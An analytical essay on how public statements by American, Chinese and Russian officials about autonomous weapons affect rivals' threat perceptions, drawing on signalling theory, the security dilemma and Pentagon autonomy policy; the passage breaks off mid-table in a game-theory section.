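# How Officials' Public Statements About Military AI Shape Rivals' Threat Perceptions

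## What officials claim about military AI and what rivals can check

Defence officials in the United States, China and Russia often speak publicly about military artificial intelligence (AI). They announce drone programmes, promise that humans will stay in control, and warn about what their rivals are building. Foreign governments can read nearly all of these statements, which may alter their *threat perception*, meaning a state's estimate of what another state could do to it and intends to do. Scholars of deterrence and arms races have long studied how much public statements affect threat perception. AI makes the question harder because foreign governments have few ways to check officials' claims about it.

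Some of these statements are *signals*, meant to change what another party believes about the speaker's abilities or intentions. Many others aren't meant that way but can still reach a rival. For example, an official answering a question at a trade fair may not be thinking of foreign listeners, but the answer can still be read in Beijing or Moscow.

### Levels of autonomy

An *autonomous weapon* is a weapon that, once switched on, can select and attack targets without further human action. The same small drone with an explosive charge, a camera and a processor may or may not meet this definition, depending on whether a person still has to choose or approve its targets.

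Under remote control, a pilot watches the drone's camera picture and flies it into a target by radio. If jamming breaks the radio link, the attack fails. Engineers can add automated functions that hold the drone's course without satellite navigation, mark vehicles in the picture, or steer the drone over the last few hundred metres towards a tank the pilot has picked. With supervised autonomy, the drone searches an area, picks a tank itself and attacks it, while an operator watches and can call the attack off. With full autonomy, the operator sets an area, a time limit and a type of target, and the drone finds and attacks a target with nobody watching.

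Supervised and full autonomy both meet the definition, so the important distinction is whether the pilot or the drone chooses the target. A video of a strike may look exactly the same whether the drone chose the tank itself or only finished an attack on a tank its pilot chose.

Most drones now used in war still depend on human operators. In *Defining Autonomy*, a July 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande count three to six people behind a typical Ukrainian or Russian strike with one camera-guided drone. They describe target recognition and navigation aids as routine in Ukraine, but write that "no one has fielded true end-to-end edge autonomy", meaning a drone that receives a goal and works out everything else on board. Later, however, they write that Russia "is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine". The two statements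 may be compatible, since their example is the V2U, a Russian drone that its makers are still improving. But a reader who remembered only the second would find Russia much more alarming. If specialists can shift between such claims within one paper, officials can do the same in public statements.

### The American directive

The main American rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, "Autonomy in Weapon Systems". Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued it in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. Under the directive, commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

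This phrase requires less than a "human in the loop", a person who approves each attack, though people often take it as a promise of one. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out that the directive does not ban autonomous weapons and that the words "human in the loop" never appear in the department's policy. An office that wants to develop such a weapon has to pass a demanding senior review or qualify for an exemption. The CSIS piece preceded the latest known revision, which the Pentagon made in January 2023. Michael Horowitz, the official in charge, called the result "not a major policy change" and told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023).

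The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that the phrase "appropriate" human judgment has lacked a clear definition. For example, a commander might conclude that a stretch of sea holds only enemy warships and release a drone to hunt there for an hour. Arguably that commander has exercised human judgment, although nobody approves each shot. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, finds no agreement even on the term "autonomous weapons". In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee tried to fill the gap in its draft of the annual defence bill. The draft would require that operators be able to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control, and that the system record how it selected targets. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, so a foreign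 reader could quote the draft as evidence of either caution or haste.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Donald Trump signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to issue an updated directive and ordered a review every year. The deadline passed on 3 September. News coverage up to 2 December showed no sign of a new text, though the Pentagon may have issued one without publicity. Until a new version is made public, foreign analysts have to work from the 2023 one.

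The written rule also does not determine what engineers and units do. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) describes an October report by a congressional watchdog on weapons and other projects with AI capabilities. Officials said these projects did not always closely follow the Pentagon's own AI guidelines. If Congress needs an audit to learn this, a foreign ministry cannot learn much about the projects by reading the guidelines.

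### Who speaks, and to whom

An American secretary of defense can set policy and announce plans but depends on Congress for money and large structural changes. In April 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth told Congress that the Pentagon would soon announce a "sub-unified command" for autonomous warfare, a headquarters under an existing command. On 30 September, in a prepared address, he announced a larger change, a separate Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported two months later that the command still needed authorization by law and had no permanent commander. The Pentagon aimed to send the president a name for the post by 7 January, and an internal memo set a deadline of 1 October 2027 for the command to reach an initial working state. A foreign officer who concluded from the September speech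 that the United States already had such a command would have been at least a year early.

The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a Pentagon body for buying and integrating drones, began in late 2025 with $225 million. The budget request for fiscal year 2027 then sought roughly $54 billion for it, according to CSIS. Rivals can look up that request, and it is good evidence of what the Pentagon wants, but it doesn't show how many working drones will follow.

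Combatant commanders, the four-star officers who lead American forces in a region such as the Pacific, know the war plans and would carry them out, but they do not set national policy. They also have reasons to sound formidable, since they want to deter an enemy and get equipment.

In China, the Central Military Commission under Xi Jinping commands the country's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). Defence ministry spokesmen state positions that others have decided. When an officer at a military academy writes about AI in a PLA newspaper or journal, outsiders often struggle to tell whether the officer is explaining agreed policy or promoting a personal idea that colleagues oppose. In Russia, the president is commander-in-chief, and what he says can become policy at once. Members of the Security Council, a body of senior officials that he chairs, can speak more bluntly without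 committing him to what they say.

A statement can come from a country's most senior official and still be uninformative. In *Code, Command, and Conflict*, Mishra, Pandey and colleagues (2025) compare remarks by the presidents of Russia, China and the United States. Vladimir Putin predicted that whoever leads in AI will rule the world, Xi Jinping called for mastery of all the core technologies, and Donald Trump promised to do whatever it takes to lead. None of them named a weapon in these remarks.

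Rivals are rarely the only audience for officials' statements and often not the main one. Officials also speak to legislators who vote on budgets, allies who want to know whether help would come, voters, and the firms that build the systems. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that AI suppliers must accept "any lawful use" of their models. The AI company Anthropic then refused to drop safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. In response, the Pentagon took what the Arms Control Association calls "unprecedented coercive actions" against the company. Although the dispute was between the Pentagon and a supplier, a reader in Beijing could still infer that the Pentagon wanted to keep the option of using AI models in fully autonomous weapons. It was less clear whether the Pentagon had already done so. According to the Congressional Research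 Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the department "is not publicly known" to run any leading AI model inside an autonomous weapon.

### Sorting the statements

An official's claim may concern the official's own forces or a rival's, and this affects what the rival can learn from it. Shephard Media's *US pledges to become “AI-first warfighting force”* covered a memo in which Hegseth pledged to build an "AI-first warfighting force", a claim about his own forces. In NSPM-11, Trump made a claim about rivals, stating that competitors use autonomous technologies "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". A Chinese general knows far better than any American how much human oversight the PLA practises, so the general learns nothing new about Chinese weapons from Trump's claim, but does learn what Washington believes, or wants others to believe.

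What a rival can infer from a statement's wording depends partly on whether the statement was scripted. Staff and lawyers normally review a presidential memorandum before the president signs it, so a foreign reader can fairly treat its wording as deliberate. An answer in an interview may reveal something the speaker should have kept hidden, or it may be careless talk.

Finally, a statement can be a boast, a threat or a promise. A boast is about ability ("we have this"), a threat is about harm under some condition ("if you invade, we will use it"), and a promise is about conduct ("a human will decide"). A single statement can combine them. In 2024, an American admiral both boasted and threatened when he spoke of turning the Taiwan Strait into a "hellscape" of drones if China invaded. An accusation against a rival is none of the three, but speakers often add one of them to it. For example,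 Trump promised "a decisive and enduring AI advantage" in the same section of NSPM-11 as the charge about oversight.

### From words to reactions

A statement normally changes a rival's conduct through fear only if the rival notices it, believes it, reads it as hostile, and acts on it. Evidence for one step is not evidence for the next. A translation in a PLA newspaper proves that somebody noticed the statement, but not that anyone believed it. Better evidence of belief is that analysts treat the claimed weapon as real, for example by working out how to defeat it. A government may also believe a claim but see little hostility in it, as when it thinks a rival's new drones are meant to defend the rival's own coast.

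The steps do not always come in order. Military planners sometimes prepare against a weapon they doubt, because the consequences of being wrong would be too serious. Officials can also seek money for a programme they already wanted by quoting a foreign boast that nobody believed. A researcher would then see a statement followed by a purchase, even though threat perception had not changed. Governments also watch budgets, exercises and wars as well as speeches, so in every case it is hard to judge whether the rival would have done the same if the official had said nothing.

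Reactions come in four kinds: a spokesman's reply, writing by analysts, a change in doctrine (the official ideas by which armed forces plan, train and fight) or in purchases, and a diplomatic move such as a proposal or a refusal to talk. The spokesman's reply comes first and gets the most press, but it is poor evidence of the others. A condemnation is cheap talk, meaning the speaker loses nothing if it is false, and the spokesman is usually addressing the home public and third countries too. Most importantly, when a ministry condemns nearly everything its rival announces, its condemnations reveal little about which announcements alarm it.

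An example with invented numbers shows how little such a reply should change an observer's estimate. Suppose the observer thinks there is a 30% chance that an American statement really alarmed the Chinese leadership, and that the ministry would condemn the statement 95% of the time if the leadership were alarmed and 90% of the time if it were not. The condemnation should raise the observer's estimate only to about 31%. A change in China's weapons purchases would be stronger evidence. If China would make that change 40% of the time if alarmed and 10% of the time if not, seeing it should raise the estimate from 30% to about 63%. But purchases take years, and by then many other things could have caused the change.

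### Why software is hard to check

Whether rivals believe an official's claim would matter less if they could check it themselves. They often can with ships and missiles. Satellites photograph hulls in dry dock, radars track test flights, and Cold War negotiators could agree on numbers of missile launchers because each side could count them.

Rivals have much less to count when they assess autonomy. CSIS describes the definition in Directive 3000.09 as "functional, not physical", meaning that it depends on the human's role rather than the machine's hardware. The small drone described above has the same body, camera and processor whether it is remotely controlled or fully autonomous. Only its code and the operator's orders differ, and satellites can't photograph either. Other evidence helps a little. A drone that completes its attack after jamming has cut the radio link must have some guidance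 on board, but a pilot may have picked the target a minute earlier. A powerful processor in the wreckage shows what software the drone could have run, but not what it was running or what its operator had permission to switch on. A software update could also change the level of autonomy across a whole fleet overnight.

Bondar and Mande argue that the decision to strike is moving out of the drone and into the command software that combines sensor reports, assigns targets and directs many drones together. They want the American definition to cover that software. Ukraine's Delta and the Pentagon's Maven Smart System are early examples, though people still make the decision to fire. If Bondar and Mande are right about this shift, an engineer could take a captured drone apart completely and still not learn whether a human had chosen its target.

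Governments could in principle let foreign inspectors read a weapon's code. They have strong reasons to refuse, since an enemy who read the code would learn how to deceive the weapon, and the inspectors could not be sure that the version they read was still in use after the inspection.

Promises of restraint are harder for rivals to check than claims of capability. A government can demonstrate an autonomous weapon, and even a demonstration designed to flatter the weapon provides some evidence. It has no comparable way to prove that it will always keep a human in control, because that promise concerns what its forces will not do in a future war. Domestic oversight does not give rivals that proof either. One American legislative provision, as summarized by AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies, would require the Pentagon to tell congressional committees within 30 days whenever it waives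 Directive 3000.09 for a weapon, with the reason and the duration. The provision also allows a classified annex, so the committees could learn details of a waiver that foreign governments never see.

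## When a rival should believe an official's words

A government that cannot inspect a rival's software can still judge a claim about it by considering which states would make that claim. An announcement of a working weapon is strong evidence if only a state that had one would make it, but no evidence if any state would. Political scientists and economists worked out most of this idea's implications while thinking about troop movements and nuclear threats, before military AI was a public issue.

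### Signals and indices

In *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), the American political scientist Robert Jervis distinguished two kinds of evidence that states have about each other, signals and indices. Jack Snyder, in *Robert Jervis* (2000), describes Jervis's signals as indications of intention that an actor can give "on the cheap", so honest and dishonest states can send the same ones. An *index* is evidence that an observer trusts because the sender seems unable to manipulate it, either because faking it would be too burdensome or because it reflects something basic about the sender.

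An official's claim that one operator can control a hundred drones is a signal. If the crew of a foreign ship near an exercise detects a hundred drones in the air and only one control link, it has something closer to an index, which is evidence that seems hard to manipulate. But if the exercising navy knows the ship is listening, it can send the drones along preprogrammed routes, which need no coordination and hardly any radio. A state that learns what evidence its rival trusts has a reason to fake it, and Jervis paid close attention to this kind of manipulation.

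Snyder writes that scholars now speak of "cheap talk" and "costly signals" where Jervis spoke of signals and indices. The two pairs of terms correspond only roughly, because a state sends a costly signal on purpose, whereas an index can reach a rival unintentionally. This is why a foreign analyst may trust an unscripted remark more than a prepared speech.

### What an announcement is worth

An example with invented numbers shows how much a rival should learn from an announcement. Suppose the rival's analysts think there is a 20% chance that a state has a working swarm, a group of drones that coordinate with one another under little human control. Suppose also that a state with a swarm always announces it, and that a state without one sometimes claims to have one.

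Among 100 such states, 20 would have a working swarm, and all 20 would announce it. If 60% of the other 80 also announced one, 20 of the 68 announcements would be true, so hearing one should raise the analysts' belief from 20% to 29%. If only 10% of the 80 announced one, 20 of the 28 announcements would be true, and belief should rise to 71%. If all 80 announced one, belief should stay at 20%. If *q* is the share of states without a swarm that announce one, belief after an announcement should be 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8*q*).

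This calculation does not depend on the wording of the announcement. Even if an admiral describes the swarm in great technical detail, the analysts should learn nothing from it if every admiral in that position would do the same.

Governments often have good reasons to hide a weapon, so it is a strong assumption that states always announce a working swarm. If half of the 20 states with working swarms kept them secret and 60% of the 80 without them still claimed to have one, only 10 of 58 announcements would be true. An announcement would then *lower* a rival's belief that the state has a working swarm, from 20% to 17%. Silence would also offer the rival little comfort, because it rules out a working swarm only if states always announce them.

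### Preparing for a weapon that may not exist

A rival also has to decide how to act on its belief. Suppose that a working swarm would do 100 units of damage to an unprepared defender, and that preparing would prevent this damage but use up resources worth 25 units. If the defender thinks there is a 20% chance that the swarm works, the expected loss from staying unprepared is 20, which is less than 25, so preparing isn't worthwhile. If the announcement raises that chance to 29%, the expected loss is about 29, and the defender should prepare, even though it still thinks the swarm probably does not work.

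An announcement changes the decision only of a defender who was already close to preparing. If 60% of states without a swarm announce one, this is a defender who had thought there was between about a 17% and a 25% chance that its rival had a swarm. A more sceptical defender would stay unprepared, and a more worried one would have prepared anyway. Guns and jammers that might stop a swarm also stop ordinary remotely controlled drones, so a defender who wants them for that purpose would buy them at an even lower estimate. If China bought such defences after an American announcement, the purchase would therefore not show that Chinese leaders believed it.

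Bluffing can also stop working if too many states do it. If states without a swarm gain when a rival spends 25 on defence, they all have a reason to claim they have one. Once more than 75% of them do, defenders who hear an announcement put the chance that the swarm is real below 25% and stop preparing. Announcements keep their effect only if something discourages at least some of these states from bluffing.

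### Costs that separate sincere states from bluffers

A *costly signal* is a statement or act that costs a bluffing sender more than a sincere one. Suppose that being believed is worth 40 to a state, and that demonstrating a swarm to foreign officers costs 10 if the swarm works and 60 if the state has to fake it. Only states with working swarms would hold demonstrations, so a rival could believe what it saw. If a demonstration cost every state 10, all of them would hold one and the rival would be back at its original estimate of 20%. Spending a lot of money is therefore not enough to make a demonstration believable, because faking it must also cost more than being believed is worth.

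*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two kinds of costly signal that leaders can use to show commitment. They can *tie their hands*, for example by making a public threat that voters would punish them for abandoning, or *sink costs* by paying at once for something such as a troop mobilization. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind. If leaders who didn't intend to fight were willing to send the same signal, rivals would stop believing it. Leaders do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs, although this creates a greater risk of war. A government that automated its response would be tying its hands further.

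Fearon acknowledged that real crises do not always follow this logic, and *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (Slantchev 2005) gives one reason. A state that mobilizes sinks costs, because it must pay whatever happens. It also improves its chances of winning a war, which makes fighting more attractive and in that sense ties its hands. When Slantchev modeled both effects together, bluffing became possible again. By the same reasoning, a state that deployed thousands of drones during a crisis might still be bluffing, however much it had spent on them.

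The leaders Fearon describes are trying to show how much they care about an issue. An official who talks about an AI weapon often also needs to show that the weapon works. An American president who staked the office's reputation on defending Taiwan would show commitment, but a Chinese analyst would learn nothing about whether American drones could find ships with their radios jammed. A test in front of foreign observers would be better evidence of that ability than any pledge.

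### Quek's four mechanisms and their use for AI

Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, argued that tied hands and sunk costs are only two of four mechanisms. The four differ in whether the sender incurs the cost now or later, and in whether the cost depends on the sender following through. Quek named the other two instalment costs and reducible costs.

*Instalment costs* are fixed costs that fall due in the future. When the United States builds a nuclear base abroad to show that it will defend an ally, the construction is a sunk cost and the upkeep is an instalment cost. Upkeep can cost more than construction. Quek estimates that maintaining one NATO nuclear base costs about $260 million a year, compared with a total of $384 million for the special infrastructure that holds the weapons at existing airbases.

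*Reducible costs* are costs that the sender bears now but can partly offset later by carrying out the threat. In October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, President John F. Kennedy announced that the United States had evacuated military families from its base at Guantánamo. Soviet military intelligence also reported an order for American hospitals to prepare for casualties. Both steps would have reduced American losses in a war, though neither would have helped win a battle, so a government that planned to back down had less reason to take them. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev received the hospital report just before he wrote to propose a peaceful settlement. He had also just learned that American forces had gone on higher alert and that Washington might be about to invade, so nobody can tell how much the hospital report influenced him.

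In 1970, Jervis was puzzled that "a great deal of modern international relations consists of signals" even though states should discount gestures that require little sacrifice. Quek uses reducible costs to help explain this. Some gestures that seem to require little sacrifice may persuade because they make a later war easier to bear.

*Decoding Intentions* (2023), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applies the same four mechanisms to AI. The table lists some of its examples alongside others from nuclear diplomacy.

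| Mechanism | When the sender pays | Effect of following through | Nuclear example | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs | Now | None | Building a base abroad | Building large facilities for testing AI systems |
| Reducible costs | Now | Offsets part of the cost | Evacuating families from a base | Investing in AI models that people can interpret more easily |
| Instalment costs | Later | None | Guarding and maintaining the base | Verifying AI systems over many years |
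| Tied hands | Later | Avoids the cost | A public threat that voters would punish a leader for dropping | A public promise to test AI models |

Most of CSET's examples are ways for a state or company to show that it will use AI responsibly, and they would do little to persuade a rival that an AI weapon works. Some are also stronger signals than others. A public promise to test AI models constrains a government only if outsiders would discover a breach and punish the government for it. Directive 3000.09 is weak by this standard because a foreign ministry would rarely learn of a breach.

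Announcing a programme costs less than carrying it out. Quek points out that a government announcing a new base has not yet sunk any cost, because it has only committed to paying later. If it might stop paying, the announcement may need some form of tied hands, meaning a penalty for backing out, to be credible. Hegseth's announcement of an Autonomous Warfare Command was a promise of this kind, and a rival should take the command more seriously once the United States has staffed it and paid for its equipment.

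CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* warns that a government can also send a costly signal without meaning to. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic may be an example, since a public fight with a leading AI company hurts the government in a way that a speech about human judgment does not.

In December 2017, Quek tested all four mechanisms in experiments with 1,707 American adults recruited online. Sunk costs, instalment costs and tied hands made a threat more credible only when the costs were high, while reducible costs raised credibility even when they were low. Chinese or Russian defence analysts may judge differently, although Quek cites research in which an elite sample responded to costly signals much as the public did. An earlier experiment by Quek gave the theory less support. Participants assigned high resolve were more willing to sink costs, but recipients were equally likely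 to give way with or without the signal.

### What moved the White House during the Berlin Crisis

*The Credibility of Public and Private Signals* (Katagiri and Min 2018) examined what governments pay attention to in a real confrontation, which experiments cannot show. It studied the Berlin Crisis of 1958–63, when the Soviet Union repeatedly threatened Western access to West Berlin. Katagiri and Min expected private threats to count for more than public ones. The theory of tied hands implies the opposite, because a leader who drops a private threat loses less. But governments make a great many public statements, to several audiences at once, so foreign officials have trouble picking out the message meant for them. The American government's monitoring service recorded more than 10,700 Soviet items on Berlin alone.

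Katagiri and Min gathered over 18,000 declassified documents. For private statements, they used State Department telegrams reporting confidential contacts with Soviet officials, and for public statements, the monitoring service's translations. To see how American leaders interpreted Soviet signals, they used internal White House papers from the Eisenhower and Kennedy presidential libraries. They used statistical models to help classify the documents by whether they showed Soviet resolve, meaning willingness to use force over Berlin, and turned the results into weekly measures. For actions, they coded events by hand from *New York Times* coverage. Their April 2018 draft lists 91 hostile military events, 81 of them stoppages of military convoys and transports. The others include nuclear or missile tests and the building of the Berlin Wall.

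Soviet actions influenced White House judgments of resolve more than private or public statements did. Private statements had a larger effect than public ones, and public statements were noisier, as Katagiri and Min had expected. They write in their draft that neither kind of statement had a "substantively noteworthy effect" compared with costly actions.

This is discouraging for an official who hopes to impress a rival with a speech about drones. But the advantage of private statements may be partly due to how the two kinds reached Washington. American diplomats selected what they thought important for their telegrams, while the monitoring service translated public statements in bulk. A few public statements could also have mattered a great deal, even if the average one mattered less than a private one. Katagiri and Min themselves date the start of the crisis from a public ultimatum in which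 Khrushchev gave the Western powers six months to leave Berlin.

The Berlin findings may also not apply well to military AI. American officials in 1958 knew a good deal about Soviet forces and were mainly unsure whether Moscow would use them. With autonomous weapons, a rival is often also unsure what the weapons can do, and a software update, unlike a stopped convoy, gives newspapers nothing to report. A study of Berlin cannot settle whether officials' words matter more in these conditions, because there is less other evidence to go on, or matter less, because they are so easy to fake.

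Governments can misread actions too. In October 1973, during a war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, President Richard Nixon's administration raised the alert level of American forces worldwide to show resolve to Moscow. According to Katagiri and Min's draft, many Soviet leaders concluded that Nixon wanted to distract Americans from the Watergate scandal. Chinese leaders could similarly misread an American drone exercise if they attributed it to a budget fight in Congress.

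### Leaders and intelligence services

Keren Yarhi-Milo argues in the article *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013) and the book *Knowing the Adversary* (2014) that even people within one government attend to different evidence. The article compares three accounts of how states judge an adversary's long-term intentions. In one, observers look at costly actions, such as withdrawal from a foreign war. In another, they look at the adversary's weapons. In Yarhi-Milo's own account, attention is selective. Political leaders rely on their own theories and on vivid impressions, especially from meeting the adversary's leaders in person, while intelligence services rely on the military inventories they spend their time counting.

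Yarhi-Milo tested the three accounts on British judgments of Nazi Germany in the 1930s and on American judgments of the Soviet Union under Jimmy Carter and in Ronald Reagan's second term. The study used interviews and more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports. Selective attention fitted the cases better than either alternative. Yarhi-Milo did not assess whether the observers were right about their adversaries, so the study does not show whether leaders or intelligence services are better judges.

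If the pattern still holds, leaders and intelligence officers in Beijing could read the same American statement quite differently. A leader is more likely to remember the word "hellscape" than a table of drone purchases, although a phrase in the press is much less vivid than a face-to-face meeting. Intelligence officers would want something they can count, so they might use the size of the drone fleet to judge how autonomous it is.

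Yarhi-Milo also argues that leaders who already distrust an adversary are less likely to accept even costly reassurance, which they may explain as a trick or a response to economic trouble, but readily accept costly evidence of hostility. A promise from Washington to keep humans in control would therefore have the least effect on distrustful leaders, who are the ones it most needs to convince.

### The case for ignoring cheap talk

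A sceptic could argue that officials' statements about military AI cannot affect rivals' threat perceptions. Peaceful and hostile states can both make a statement that requires no sacrifice or risk, so a sensible rival should ignore it. Yarhi-Milo describes the advice to ignore such "cheap talk" as part of the theory of costly signals, and the swarm example supports it when every state makes the same announcement.

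In practice, observers do not consistently follow this advice. The leaders Yarhi-Milo studied gave weight to personal impressions that the other side had risked little to create. In the Berlin documents, private statements had more influence than public ones, even though, under the theory of tied hands, officials risk less when they speak privately.

A sensible rival should not dismiss everything an official says. *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), by the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, shows why. In its model, a sender knows something that a receiver does not and sends a message. The receiver then chooses an action that affects them both. The message itself has no direct effect on either of them, but it can be informative if their interests overlap enough.

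Suppose a drone's quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and a rival prepares for the average quality it expects. The official describing the drone wants the rival to overestimate its quality by 10 points, which would help to deter an attack. A larger error might provoke a build-up that left both sides less safe. The rival would not believe an exact score, because it would expect the official to exaggerate. But it can believe the official's choice between "modest" and "strong" if both sides understand that "strong" means above 30.

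Suppose a drone has a quality of 30 and the official wants the rival to prepare for 40. If the official calls it "modest", the rival assumes a quality between 0 and 30 and prepares for 15. If the official calls it "strong", the rival assumes a quality between 30 and 100 and prepares for 65. Both are 25 points away from 40, so an official who minds errors equally in either direction has no reason to prefer one word. The official prefers "modest" for a worse drone and "strong" for a better one, so the rival learns something true even though neither word carries a penalty. If the official wanted an overestimate of 25 points or more, the official would call every drone "strong" and the rival would ignore the statement.

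Trager (2010), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, reached the related conclusion that a state can learn something about a hostile rival's intentions from its threats. Trager's model lets a threatened state build arms, find new allies or strike first, whereas many crisis models let it only stand firm or back down. Because a threat can provoke these reactions, a state with little to gain from a confrontation has a reason to keep quiet, and this makes the threats that are made informative. War can also occur in this model when a determined state keeps quiet about intentions that would have persuaded its rival to avoid war. Trager's *Multi-Dimensional Diplomacy* finds that words alone can also change beliefs when two states are arguing over two issues at once.

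A rival should give little weight to a statement that an official would make whatever the facts. If a service chief who needs money from Congress would praise a drone programme whether or not the drones worked, a Chinese analyst should learn almost nothing from the praise. The same chief's admission that the drones had failed a test would be much more informative, because the chief has little reason to invent a failure.

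## How statements meant to deter can make a rival feel less safe

An official who describes a new weapon to deter a rival needs the rival to believe both that the weapon works and that it won't be used if the rival keeps the peace. If the rival believes only that the weapon works, it may prepare for an attack that nobody was planning. Both countries can then end up less safe than if the official had said nothing, even if the statement was true and credible.

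### The security dilemma

Political scientists call the wider problem the *security dilemma*. When a state takes steps to make itself safer, it makes its rival less safe, and the rival responds in kind. John Herz coined the term in 1950, according to the Quincy Institute's *Does Anyone Still Understand the 'Security Dilemma'?* (2022), and Robert Jervis, whose work on signals and indices appears above, was among those who later analysed it in detail. Herz started from the fact that no authority stands above states to protect them. Each has to look after itself without being sure what the others intend, and when one gathers power for protection, its neighbours have a reason to gather more.

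In a passage that the NonZero Newsletter quotes, Jervis wrote that states seeking the ability to defend themselves "get too much and too little". They get too much because the same forces could be used to attack, and too little because their neighbours feel menaced and arm themselves in response. This can happen without any misunderstanding, because a government that correctly judges its rival to be peaceful today may still worry about who will command the rival's weapons in ten years.

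In a speech, officials can announce planned weapons and their purpose years before the weapons exist. A rival that believes the speech can therefore start responding to drones that nobody has built yet and that Congress may never fund.

### Offence, defence and telling them apart

Jervis argued in "Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma" (1978) that two variables determine how severe the dilemma is. The first is whether offence has the advantage, meaning that it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to defend one's own. This depends partly on whether a state must spend more than a dollar on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on attacking forces, and partly on how much a state gains by striking first. The second is whether forces that protect a state look different from forces that threaten its neighbours.

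| | Offensive and defensive forces look alike | Offensive and defensive forces look different |
|---|---|---|
| **Offence has the advantage** | Most dangerous: a state that wants only safety has to buy forces that threaten others | A peaceful state can show its intentions, but attacking still pays |
| **Defence has the advantage** | The dilemma remains, but both sides can be fairly safe at once | Safest: a state can protect itself without alarming anyone |

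It is hard to say whether autonomous systems favour attack or defence. A cheap attack drone can force a defender to fire an interceptor that costs many times more, which favours the attacker. But drones that watch a front line day and night can also destroy vehicles as they gather for an advance, which favours whoever is holding the ground. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) judges that current evidence may tilt the balance towards defence. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) doubts that a single balance can be defined for hacking, since the phrase can refer to how tempting an attack is, how much damage it does or how much effort it takes, and the same difficulty applies to drones.

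Claims about first strikes are probably the most alarming. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports fears that AI could find and destroy a country's submarines and mobile missile launchers, leaving it unable to retaliate after a nuclear attack. James Fearon, the theorist of costly signals, thinks countermeasures could defeat such efforts. Rendall and colleagues point out that even if he is right, unjustified worries might still make states quick to attack in a crisis. By this reasoning, an official does more harm by boasting that AI can find anything at sea than by boasting of drones that guard a harbour.

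It is hard to tell whether an autonomous system is meant for attack or defense. A coastal gun set in concrete can only defend the coast. A short-range drone based on the same coast also looks defensive, but it can be loaded onto a ship and used to attack. Because a drone's hardware reveals so little about its purpose, a rival has to rely more on other evidence, including what officials say the drone is for. Their statements therefore influence the rival more than statements about a coastal gun would, even though a claim about purpose is usually easy to make whether or not it is true.

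### Two models of tough talk

In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Jervis contrasted two explanations of why rivals go to war. In the *deterrence model*, the rival wants to expand and is looking for weakness, as Germany was in 1938. War starts because the rival doubts its opponents' strength or resolve, so officials should talk tough, and conciliatory speeches are dangerous. In the *spiral model*, the rival is mainly afraid, as many historians think the European powers were in 1914. Tough talk confirms its fears and leads it to arm, so officials should offer *reassurance*, which is any statement or act intended to persuade the rival that a capability will not be used against it.

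*Fear Factor* (Glaser 2024) draws the same distinction between "greedy" and "insecure" states. The standard advice for dealing with a greedy state is to strengthen one's military advantages and communicate resolve. When dealing with an insecure state, policymakers have to consider the security dilemma.

Officials rarely know which kind of rival they face. Suppose a tough statement benefits the speaker's country by 3 units if the rival is greedy, because it prevents an attack, and harms the country by 2 units if the rival is only afraid, because it sets off a build-up. The statement is worth making if the chance that the rival is greedy exceeds 40%. Two advisers who put that chance at 60% and 20% would disagree about whether to make the statement, even if they agreed about every technical fact in it.

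Many people seem to turn to the deterrence model before weighing the odds. *Shooting from the Hip*, by Rathbun, Pomeroy and Kertzer, found that intuitive thinking favours standing firm and retaliating, while careful thinking tends towards diplomacy. The evidence came from an experiment that put people under time pressure, a survey of thinking styles, a large text analysis of American foreign policy elites in the Cold War, and a case study of Ronald Reagan. Officials may therefore be more inclined to threaten when they have seconds to answer a reporter than when they have a week to draft a speech.

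Threatening statements can also make it harder for a rival's leaders to back down. Quek and Johnston (2018), in *Can China Back Down?*, asked Chinese respondents in 2015 how they would judge a leader who made concessions in a territorial dispute. Approval rose above its baseline when the leader promised economic sanctions instead of force, appealed to China's peaceful identity, cited the cost of conflict to China's development or accepted United Nations mediation. It fell below the baseline when the leader backed down in response to American military threats, especially among nationalists and hawks. If public opinion constrains Chinese leaders, an American threat may make it harder for them to grant the concession it demands.

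China's own threats may have a similar effect abroad. Chubb (2024), in *Chinese Nationalism, PRC Resolve, and Crisis Escalation*, surveyed 799 international affairs experts in nine countries about a hypothetical crisis involving their own country. After Beijing "went public", the experts' policy preferences generally moved against Beijing's interests. But the scenario combined a public threat with online outrage and street demonstrations, so the threat may have caused only part of the shift.

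Neither survey disproves the deterrence model, because a threat that angers a public and hardens foreign experts' positions could still persuade a leader that an invasion would fail.

### A game of restraint and arming

A simple game shows how a statement could start a build-up that neither side wants. Two states each decide whether to arm with autonomous weapons or hold back. The numbers are invented and show what each outcome is worth to the state making the choice.

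| | The other state holds back | The other state arms |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 4 | 0 |
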